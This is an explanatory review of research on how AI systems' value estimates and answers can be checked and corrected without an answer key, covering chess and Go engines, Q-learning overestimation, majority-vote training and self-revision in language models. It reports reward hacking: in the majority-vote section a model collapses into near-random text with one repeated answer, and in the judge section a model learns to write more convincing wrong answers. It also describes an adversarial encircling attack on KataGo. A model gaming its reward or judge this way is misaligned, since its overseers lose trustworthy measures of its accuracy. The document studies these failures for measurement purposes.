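With noisy data, the method that minimized the Bellman error had a far smaller Bellman error than fitted Q-evaluation but six times the value error. The pattern was the same for the other four robots, and fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every noisy dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues did find a strong correlation between the two errors within a single training method when the data came from the expert itself. A falling Bellman error during such a training run is therefore some evidence of improvement, but it is poor evidence when a revision changes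 the training method or when the data come from a different policy. The Bellman error is weakest at detecting estimates that are too high nearly everywhere, a common fault of trained value functions.

### What contradictions can prove

An internal check gives much stronger evidence when it fails than when it passes. The rules of chess guarantee that certain positions have the same value, even when that value is unknown, so a system that gives them different values must be wrong about at least one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* uses this to find errors in Leela Chess Zero without an oracle. Swapping the colours and mirroring the board changes only a position's appearance. So does rotating the board, if there are no pawns and no castling rights. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result. Playing the engine's own recommended move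 should also leave its evaluation roughly unchanged.

Leela usually passed. Its evaluations run from −1 to +1, and swapping the colours changed them by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 percent of 400,000 positions from a game database. A second test used 200,000 generated positions without pawns and measured the largest difference in evaluation across seven rotations and reflections of each. The difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2 percent of these positions and 0.25 in 0.6 percent. A few failures were drastic. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68 percent and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force mate.

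The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If two positions have the same true value but their estimates differ by 0.5, the two errors must add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The check doesn't show which estimate is worse or set a maximum for the error, because both estimates could be wrong by far more than they differ. A program that evaluated every position as 0 would pass all of these checks.

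*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a language model's consistency can diverge from its accuracy. The model, Qwen3-8B, learned from example analyses to list candidate moves in a chess position, give each a win rate and choose one. In 96 percent of test positions, it chose the move it had given the highest win rate. But it found the best move in only 21 percent, and its win rates differed from Stockfish's by an average of 31 percentage points. After further training that rewarded only the final answer, it found the best move in 53 percent of positions, but its consistency fell to 72 percent and the average error in its win rates rose to 45 points. Anyone who judged this training by consistency would have concluded that the model had become worse at choosing moves.

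Contradictions can still help a system correct itself. Suppose Leela evaluates a position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.3, and the true value is 0.5. The estimates are off by 0.4 and 0.2, but their average, 0.6, is off by only 0.1 because one estimate is too high and the other too low. If the position is instead lost, with a value of −1, both estimates are too high, by 1.9 and 1.3, and their average is still off by 1.6. Averaging is therefore a form of self-correction that needs no outside reference, but it removes only errors that differ between equivalent positions. Consistent errors remain, as in Goldman's example of unreliable eyesight.

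Searching longer also made Leela more consistent, though only slowly. Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The number of contradictions an experimenter finds also depends on how they look for them. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

### Training on majority votes

Similarly, a developer can have a language model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer, which is right more often than a single attempt. Some training methods use that answer in place of an answer key. Attempts that match it earn a reward of 1, others earn 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

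Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem. They measured the model's accuracy against the correct answers to competition problems it had not trained on. At its peak, training only on the model's agreement with itself roughly doubled that accuracy. On two of the three training sets, this matched the best result of ordinary training with correct answers.

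On the hardest training set, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the model's reward jumped to its highest level. Shafayat and colleagues found that its output had become nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This strategy is optimal because the reward depends only on agreement, and a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself.

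Even without such an extreme shortcut, maximizing this reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves. In an invented example, a model answers one question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 30 percent of the time. On a second question, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. If training affects each question separately, accuracy rises to 100 percent on the first question and falls to 0 on the second. Average accuracy improves from 35 to 50 percent, but the model can no longer solve the second question. Agreement rises to 100 percent on both, so it can't be used to tell which question the model now gets wrong.

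In practice, what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on unlabelled test questions modestly improved even the majority answer. The risk is with questions where the majority answer is wrong.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call the resulting decline the "consensus trap" and measured it by comparing the rewards with the real answers. They measured the accuracy of the majority answers separately from the accuracy of the rewards. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and ten attempts give 15 four times, 10 three times, 9 twice and 12 once. The majority answer, 15, is wrong, but the five attempts that gave 10 or 9 still correctly receive no reward, so half of the rewards are right. If training then leads all ten attempts to give 15, all ten rewards are wrong.

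This is roughly what happened when Pan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes. At first about 95 percent of the rewards were right, but the share fell to about 80 percent as the model's answers became less varied. Throughout training, only about 70 percent of the majority answers were right.

Their remedy has the same model check the reasoning behind the majority answer and discards the question if most of the checks fail. The model learns to check by treating majority answers as right and rare answers as wrong. This kept more than 90 percent of the rewards accurate, and the share of majority answers that were right rose from 75 to 88 percent, partly because questions were discarded. Across three models, average accuracy on separate benchmarks was also 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority votes alone. Checking the reasoning can thus catch some mistakes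 that voting misses, but a wrong majority answer that passes the check would still earn a reward.

Other results suggest that success depends on what the model already knew. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that among the models they first tested, only those with specialized mathematical training benefited from majority-vote rewards. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding models for being certain of their answers led to collapse in every setting. The researchers got majority-vote rewards to work for a Llama model that had previously failed, but only by first training it on detailed solutions. They had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the model's training had already relied on an outside reference.

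Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to keep the original model's majority answers fixed, so that the model could no longer raise its reward by changing which answers counted as correct. Another was to train only on the third of the problems where the model's answers already agreed most. They could also tell when to stop training by tracking accuracy on 1 percent of the problems. This required the real answers to those problems, but that small outside reference was enough to detect a failure that did not show up in the model's own reward.

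### Judges without an answer key

A developer can also have a model judge each answer individually. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the correct one, and was then trained to favour those it had accepted. To leave room for errors, Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its initial accuracy at about 21 percent. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94 percent of answers, up from 72 percent, but accuracy against the answer key was 20 percent. The model had learned to write more convincing wrong answers. When Zhou instead rewarded the same model for correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed the same.

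The possible size of this gap depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *a* be the accuracy of the answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*

Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. With an initial accuracy of 21 percent, the limit was 79 points, and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84 percent, so the limit was 16 points, and the gap reached 9. A judge's approval is therefore least trustworthy for systems that make many mistakes, which are the ones that most need correcting.

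Using other models as judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou gave the same answers to several judges that weren't used in training and counted how many wrong answers they accepted.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |
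| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The last row comes from a different procedure. The judge solves the problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It can then accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own solving accuracy

where the solving accuracy is for the problems that the original answers got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93 percent of the problems, so it should accept at most 7 percent of wrong answers. The limit also provides a test of independence. When Zhou showed the judge an answer and merely told it to recompute the solution, it accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers, ten times the limit, so the answers it saw must have influenced its verdicts. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted only 1.2 percent, even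 though the other answer was still in view.

Using this stricter judge for the training rewards prevented the score inflation. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

Having a judge commit to its own solution before evaluating others works only if the judge can solve the problems. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for programming tasks and compared their approval with the results of hidden tests. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap between approval and test results from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 59 to 64 points.

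The mathematics result also depends on a large difference in ability. The same model was right about 93 percent of the time when it solved problems as a judge, but only about 20 percent of the time when it had to answer without reasoning. This gap made the judge close to an outside reference. If a model's second attempt failed on the same problems as its first, its solving accuracy on those problems would be zero and the limit would be 100 percent. If the model also repeated its wrong answers, it would accept all of them.

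## How wrong are learned value functions, and does further learning repair them?

A learned value function can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in some situations. Systems that choose actions using their own value estimates tend to overrate those actions, and networks are least reliable in situations that training rarely covered. More training removes many of these errors, but it can also spread them to other estimates.

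### Why the best-looking action looks too good

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate towards a target made up of the reward and the discounted value of the best next action:

target = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Taking the maximum causes the overestimation. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions the figure is about 0.56, and with a hundred it is about 2.51. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) traces the overestimation to using the same estimates to choose the action and to value it. An action with a positive error is more likely to be chosen,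 and the same error then enters the target.

In a task with many steps, each inflated target raises the next one. For example, a task might have no rewards, so every true value is 0, with ten actions in each state and a discount factor of 0.99. If fresh noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 affects every target, choosing the maximum adds 0.154 per step. The overestimate *B* settles where *B* = 0.99 × (*B* + 0.154), at about 15.

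*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes a simulation of this effect with zero-mean noise added to the estimates in the target. Q-learning converged to values above the optimum. The noise had little effect on SARSA, which averages over the actions the agent would take instead of using the maximum, but SARSA learned more slowly.

The noise doesn't cancel out over time because the maximum selects estimates that are too high and passes them on, while an estimate that is too low often drops out because another action looks better. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate bounds for positive and negative errors, and the bound for negative errors is tighter. These are upper bounds, so an individual training run may not show the difference.

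More experience reduces the noise, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) analyses a simple task with *k* equally good actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ. After *n* episodes, the expected overestimate is at least of the order of σ√(*k* log *k* / *n*), so halving this minimum takes four times as many episodes.

### Comparing estimates with what the system earned

Hado van Hasselt proposed the best-known remedy, Double Q-learning, in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates that learn from different experience. One set picks the action it rates highest, and the other supplies that action's value. In the ten-action example, the second set's error is independent of the choice, so the expected estimate is 0 instead of 1.54. If the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate, because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action.

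Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested a deep-network version of Double Q-learning on Atari games in 2015. They let the trained networks play, added up the discounted rewards, and compared these returns with the networks' predictions. Ordinary deep Q-learning's predictions were much higher than its returns in several games, and in some its score fell while its predictions kept rising. Double Q-learning's predictions were closer to the returns.

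Double Q-learning only partly corrects overestimation. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reports a comparison with Q-learning on a textbook task in which one option looks attractive only because of noise. The agent explores at random a tenth of the time, so it should take that option in 5 percent of episodes. Q-learning substantially overestimated the option. Double Q-learning came close to 5 percent but stayed slightly above it even after converging.

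Methods that use the maximum still overestimate values in recent measurements. *QSIM* (2026) measures this bias for teams of agents in simulated StarCraft battles by subtracting the actual discounted return from the estimated value of the team's joint action. QMIX, an established method for training such teams, developed a substantial positive bias. Replacing the maximum with an average weighted by action similarity brought the estimates closer to the returns.

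Overestimation also appears on real robots. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests HIL-SERL, a method in which a person steps in when the robot goes wrong. HIL-SERL trains a *critic*, a network whose value estimates guide the training of the network that chooses actions. The experimenters compared the critic's estimates with the returns that followed, using stretches of suboptimal behaviour from successful episodes in which a person had stepped in. The critic's estimates were too high on all five tasks, by an average of 0.019 when picking up an object and 0.114 when inserting one. The critic probably overestimates what the robot could achieve alone by more than this, because these returns include the benefit of the human's help.

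### Networks against solved games

A solved game lets an experimenter compare a system's value estimates with the results of perfect play, rather than with the returns the system itself achieves. In the smallest solved games, the experimenter can check every position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) does this for an AlphaZero-style network trained on tic-tac-toe. The network's value estimates were poor for positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In many positions, its move probabilities favoured a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss, an error that a test of its moves alone would have missed.

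Haque and colleagues compared the moves of Leela Chess Zero with endgame tablebases. From nine types of ending with three or four pieces, they used every distinct legal position in which at least one move would be a mistake, meaning that it would turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested an early network, saved after 60 training updates, and a much stronger later one. Each network chose moves on its own and with a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations in a series of simulations and combines the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches.

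The table adds up the counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, from the master's thesis behind the study, Haque (2021).

| Network | No search | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 115,659 | 79,991 |
| Later | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

The early network made a mistake in 10 percent of the positions and the later one in 0.23 percent. Even with 1,600 simulations, the early network made more mistakes than the later one did without any search. Further learning therefore repaired most of the errors, although some of the improvement may come from the later network's larger size.

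Haque also sampled about 830,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The later network's error rate on these was 1.86 percent without search and 0.028 percent with 1,600 simulations. Haque then grouped the positions in each ending by the number of moves to a forced mate. The network made more mistakes in groups that contained few positions, even when the mate was close. This fits the tic-tac-toe result, but Haque counted positions in the tablebase and did not count how often they occurred in Leela's training games.

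Other networks make mistakes in different kinds of positions. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested both engines' networks without search. In winning positions with a rook on each side, Stockfish made a mistake 1.63 percent of the time and Leela 0.23 percent. In winning positions with queen and bishop against a pawn, the rates were 0.4 percent for Stockfish and 1.14 percent for Leela. When Stockfish made mistakes with queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 percent of cases, even though a human player would find those positions easiest.

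Some Go endgames that split into separate local fights can be solved exactly. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver for such positions to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. On 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo's strong network chose a correct move 58 percent of the time without search and 74 percent with a short search. In a set of mostly easier positions from perfectly played games, the figures were 94 and 98 percent. When KataGo played such winning positions to the end against the solver, it won 90.8 percent of the games.

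### Nim, where a small change reverses the result

Chess networks benefit because similar positions usually have similar values. Nim lacks this property. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing each heap as a sum of distinct powers of two shows who will win with best play. The player to move loses if every power of two appears an even number of times across the heaps.

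For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 break down into 1, 2 + 1, 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 + 1. Here 1 appears four times, and 2 and 4 twice each, so the player to move loses. Adding a heap of 9 makes the position a win, because the player can remove that heap. Removing a single counter from any heap also changes the *parity* of some of these counts (whether they are odd or even), so a network can't judge a position by its resemblance to others.

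In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. They compared its value network's estimates with the exact rule, counting a positive estimate as a predicted win and a negative one as a predicted loss.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
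| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

Training losses fell, and the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose, although on seven heaps the rating eventually levelled off. Developers usually watch these measures, but they improved while the program's value estimates on the largest board remained useless for telling wins from losses.

By the winning rule, only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90 percent. The network's 90 percent accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that it had learned the rule. On seven heaps, about 94 percent of positions are wins, so 50 percent accuracy on a random sample is much worse than always predicting a win.

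Part of the failure may arise because the oracle assumes perfect play, while the value network learns from the program's own games. On seven heaps the program chose moves hardly better than at random, and such a player wins from a theoretically won position only about half the time. An estimate near zero can therefore be roughly right for the program's own play.

Zhou and Riis ran two experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the table for choosing moves was about twice as accurate as the network it replaced, which suggests that the network had trouble representing the rule. The table for values did about as well as the value network. In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy no longer involved parity. Within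 ten rounds of training, the program learned to play this version well.

These results are good evidence that parity makes it hard for the network to learn which moves to choose. They are weaker evidence about the value network, because both experiments used five heaps, and the value network's accuracy collapsed only on larger boards.

### Critics in language-model training

Developers also use value functions to train language models to solve problems in several steps. In PPO, a widely used training method, a critic estimates the chance that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. A step's *advantage* is how much it raises this estimate. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely, so errors in the critic's estimates can reinforce the wrong steps.

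The critic is easy to check in language tasks. An experimenter can give a partial solution back to the model that wrote it, sample several continuations, and calculate the share that reach the right answer. Like any average of rollouts, this share is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the partial solution's value.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *VinePPO* for models trained on mathematics problems. The critic's estimates were biased, and it barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. The researchers then trained models with the critic replaced by the average outcome of such continuations, leaving the other PPO settings unchanged. The new method reached higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. It also matched the best results of the other methods in as little as a third of the time.

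VinePPO replaces the critic rather than repairing it. The critic had trained alongside the model throughout, on the results of the model's own attempts, but its value estimates were still poor. Work from 2025 and 2026 offers several explanations.

Critics smooth over sharp changes in value. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares critics' estimates with the average outcomes of continuations at several stages of training. The averages often changed sharply within a single response while the critic's estimates stayed almost flat. Suppose a faulty step halfway through a solution lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2. A critic that estimates 0.5 throughout has no bias on average, but it gives the faulty step an advantage of 0 instead of −0.6. The paper attributes the flatness partly to the squared-error training objective, which discourages differences between positions in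 the text, and partly to repeated updates from nearly identical neighbouring positions.

Another explanation, from the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is that critics often start out biased because developers build them from a reward model, a network that scores answers. PPO also usually discounts information from later in a response. With a discount of 0.95 per token, the final reward keeps only 0.6 percent of its weight 100 tokens earlier, so a critic learns little about the beginning of a long solution.

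In the experiments of *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), larger critics did not consistently make smaller errors, and the errors depended heavily on the random starting point of training. The paper proposes a critic that reasons in words before it estimates a value.

Developers have responded to these problems differently. *ProAct* (2026) uses averaged rollouts for agents because critics give unstable estimates on long tasks. *S3AC* (2026) keeps the critic but changes how it starts and how it learns, and applies the method to a 397-billion-parameter model. The failure that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured is therefore not inevitable in critics, but ordinary continued training doesn't seem to remove it.

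### When acting on a mistake corrects it

An agent can correct an overestimate by acting on it. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between slot machines and then sees the payout. If it overrates one machine, it will choose that machine, see a disappointing payout and lower its estimate. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this *corrective feedback* in *DisCor*. It works less well for underestimates, because an agent that avoids a machine learns nothing more about it.

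Corrective feedback can fail when the agent's targets come from its own estimates. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree-shaped task in which the agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each branching point, and receives a reward only at the bottom. The agent updates each estimate above the bottom using the estimates just below it. It visits the top on every attempt but each of the lowest points only occasionally. Until it corrects the lowest estimates, each visit to the top trains the top estimate towards a wrong target.

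A neural network makes this worse because it uses the same parameters for many states, so an update based on a wrong target can change estimates elsewhere that were already right. In the tree, learning needed only a few rounds when the updates started at the bottom and moved upwards, but it failed to settle when they followed the agent's own visits. Kumar and colleagues also prove that for some tasks the number of rounds grows exponentially with the task's depth, even if the network can represent the right values almost exactly and the training data include every possible step.

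They then measured the effect on small problems with known optimal values, which served as the oracle. They averaged the absolute value error over the states that the current policy reaches. With data from the current policy alone, this error fell quickly at first and then stopped well above zero. With data from all earlier policies, the error sometimes rose sharply, even after the agent had been performing almost optimally. In the states that the agent visited most, the error tended to increase for long periods, but when the training targets were the true values, it decreased until learning had finished.

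Their remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to updates whose targets are probably wrong:

weight ∝ exp(−estimated error of the target / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the method reduces the weight of updates with doubtful targets. If τ is 1, an update with an estimated target error of 0.1 counts about 18 times as much as one with an estimated error of 3. A second network learns these error estimates by adding up Bellman errors over later steps. In the tree, the updates near the bottom would count most at first, because their targets are mainly real rewards. As the value estimates there improved, the updates higher up would gain weight.

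On the small problems, reweighting steadily reduced the measured value error. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that set the weights using the oracle's true errors. It did somewhat better, so DisCor's error estimates were imperfect but useful. A common alternative, giving *more* weight to updates with large Bellman errors, worked poorly when rewards were rare. It concentrates training where the estimate and its target differ most, even if the target is wrong.

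DisCor also helped on larger tasks. In a set of ten simulated robot tasks, its success rate was about 50 percent higher than the same method achieved without reweighting, and it made progress on seven tasks instead of three. But exact values don't exist for these tasks, so the direct evidence that reweighting repairs value estimates comes from the small problems.

### Encircled groups in Go

A program can also keep an error for years because its usual opponents never exploit it. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Husna and Müller report that it won over 99 percent of games when KataGo played without search and more than 97 percent when KataGo used some search.

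The most effective attack led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, which the attacker then surrounded from outside. KataGo rated the ring as safe and its own win as almost certain until it could no longer prevent the capture. The attacking program was otherwise a weak player, and people could learn its method and use it to beat strong Go programs.

This error is a good test of repair because the developers knew what it was and could produce examples. KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encircling attack.

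Retraining therefore corrected KataGo's judgment of familiar examples but did not teach it to judge encircled groups reliably in general. Retesting it with only the original attack would have made the repair look successful. The new attackers found the remaining error because they searched for it, whereas ordinary games rarely produce the positions that expose it.

### Search as an internal teacher

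Game programs can also correct errors by looking further ahead. AlphaZero's training depends on this. Its search usually finds better moves than the network alone, and training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the search.

Search can make a program much stronger without changing what its network has learned. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) added a tree search to a small chess network whose parameters stayed fixed. The program's rating rose by 286 Elo points with 800 simulations per move, and by 519 points with 12,800. But training the network further through self-play, without Stockfish's evaluations, did not raise it above its earlier level. These experiments ran on only two computers, so they don't show that self-play fails in general. AlphaZero started from random play and became far stronger, using much more computing power.

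How well the search corrects the network depends on the estimates it combines. Each simulation adds the network's evaluation of a new position to an average for the moves that led there. With more simulations, this average outweighs the network's initial move preferences. The search can then recover from a poor initial preference if the values are accurate, but inaccurate values can steer it toward worse moves for a long time.

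In one position from Haque's thesis, the player to move can win with either of two king moves, while a third only draws. The network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39, on a scale where a draw is 0 and a win is 1. The search initially ranked the drawing move highest and settled on a winning one only after about 12,000 simulations.

A longer search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In another of Haque's positions, the program chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to moves that only draw and did not return to a winning move until after about 80,000. An experimenter who compared the initial choice with the choice after 1,600 simulations would have concluded that search had made the choice worse. Husna and Müller found similar reversals in Go. For KataGo's strong network, the share of correct moves first rose with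 longer searches and then declined, even though the longest searches used over 100,000 visits.

Sometimes a search hardly examines the right move. In one Nim position, Zhou and Riis's network gave a losing move a prior probability of 97.4 percent. The value network correctly rated the position after that move as very bad for the player who made it. But the program failed to find the only winning move after four million simulations, because the search relied on the move probabilities to choose which moves to examine.

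A network trained on search results can also learn the search's errors. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, describe how Stockfish's first neural network learned to predict the engine's older evaluation after a search of moderate depth. They also tested Stockfish on a chess puzzle in which White has a deeply hidden win. At a nominal depth of 30 half-moves, the engine gave White a 16 percent chance of winning. At depth 39, it found the right first move and gave White 91 percent. A network trained on the shallower result would have learned the wrong evaluation, and checking it against that same result would not have revealed the error. The puzzle was composed to be difficult, so such large reversals are unusual.

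Some chess engines, including Stockfish, use the same idea to adjust their evaluations during a game, a technique called *correction history*. A position's *static evaluation* is the score the engine gives it without looking ahead. When a search returns a different score, the engine stores part of the difference in a table indexed by features of the position, such as its pawn structure. It then adds the stored correction to its static evaluation of other positions with those features.

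For example, suppose the static evaluation is +0.20 pawns and the search returns −0.40. The gap is −0.60, and the engine might store a quarter of it, −0.15. If it later reaches a position with the same pawn structure and a static evaluation of +0.30, it uses +0.15 instead. The engine has carried a correction over to a related position, which a longer search of a single position doesn't do. But the network hasn't changed, so the correction lasts only as long as the table.

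The gap to a deeper search does not measure value error, because the search gets most of its scores by applying the same static evaluation to later positions, so it is not an outside reference. If the engine overrates a type of pawn structure by half a pawn, and that structure remains on the board throughout the search, the static and searched scores are both half a pawn too high. The gap is then zero, so the engine stores no correction.

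The search gets outside information when it reaches a checkmate, a draw under the rules or a position in a tablebase. These results don't depend on the engine's estimates, and they can correct its estimates of earlier positions. In one of Haque's pawn endings, the network initially rated a winning move as close to a draw. The search switched to that move only after about 2,700 simulations, once it reached later positions that the network correctly evaluated as almost certain wins. The network's more accurate evaluations of those positions corrected its estimate of the earlier one, but only a tablebase could confirm that the new estimate was right.

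## Can language models correct their own answers without being told they are wrong?

Sometimes they can, mainly on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On most other problems, models asked to revise their answers change right ones as well as wrong ones, so their overall accuracy often changes little. Training has made models much less likely to spoil right answers, but it has done less to help them fix wrong ones.

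### The standard test and its history

The standard test uses the external oracle only to score answers. The model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers the question again with the review available.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues pointed out that two early self-correction methods, RCI and Reflexion, checked each new answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right. Under this rule, even a model that guessed at random would score higher with more attempts. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent with the rule. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and its accuracy fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds. GPT-4 improved from 95.5 to 97.5 percent with the rule and fell to 89.0 percent without it.

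Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 review their answers, and none raised accuracy on GSM8K or on commonsense questions. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

They also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. One involved multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers, and didn't account for the number of responses this requires. Three copies of GPT-3.5 produced nine responses per question and reached 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

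Self-Refine, in which a model alternates between criticizing and rewriting its work, reported a rise from 44 to 67 percent on a writing task with fixed requirements. But its review prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 percent before any revision, and revision lowered its score to 75.1 percent.

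### Where revision now helps

More recent results are better but depend strongly on the task. Stav and colleagues tested five models on seven measures without outside feedback. Three of the measures were word games. For the other four, the table shows the percentage of all items that went from wrong to right, then the percentage that went from right to wrong. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The last column shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fourth.

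| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 32.5 / 2.1 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| BBEH, open answers | 12.7 / 4.1 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 8.5 / 9.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 9.0 / 6.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

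The largest gains came on the satisfiability problems. Finding values that make a logical formula true can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, and revision removed about two thirds of a model's errors on average.

On the multiple-choice version of BBEH, accuracy barely changed for three of the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 35.0 to 34.5 percent, even though more than a quarter of its answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

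The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5 to 20.0 percent, but it changed 63 percent of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku did so with 77 percent. Many of the correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, since a model that could reliably answer these questions would be unlikely to change most of its correct answers. Revision can raise such a low score even if it mostly replaces one guess with another.

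In the word games, revision produced a statistically significant gain in 5 of 15 combinations of model and game. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each BBEH subtask by how easily a solver could verify an answer. Gains from revision tended to be larger on subtasks rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

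The study doesn't compare revision with repeated sampling, although a revised answer takes two or three model calls and a first answer takes one. Even on satisfiability, fresh attempts might have corrected about as many errors as revision did, if most failures were bad luck and not especially hard formulas. Claude Haiku corrected 74 percent of its wrong answers there, and 76 percent of its first attempts were right. The low rates of spoiling right answers are better evidence of real checking. Mistral was right only a third of the time initially, so an unchecked second attempt would probably have replaced many of its right answers with wrong ones, but revision did this to only 6 percent of them.

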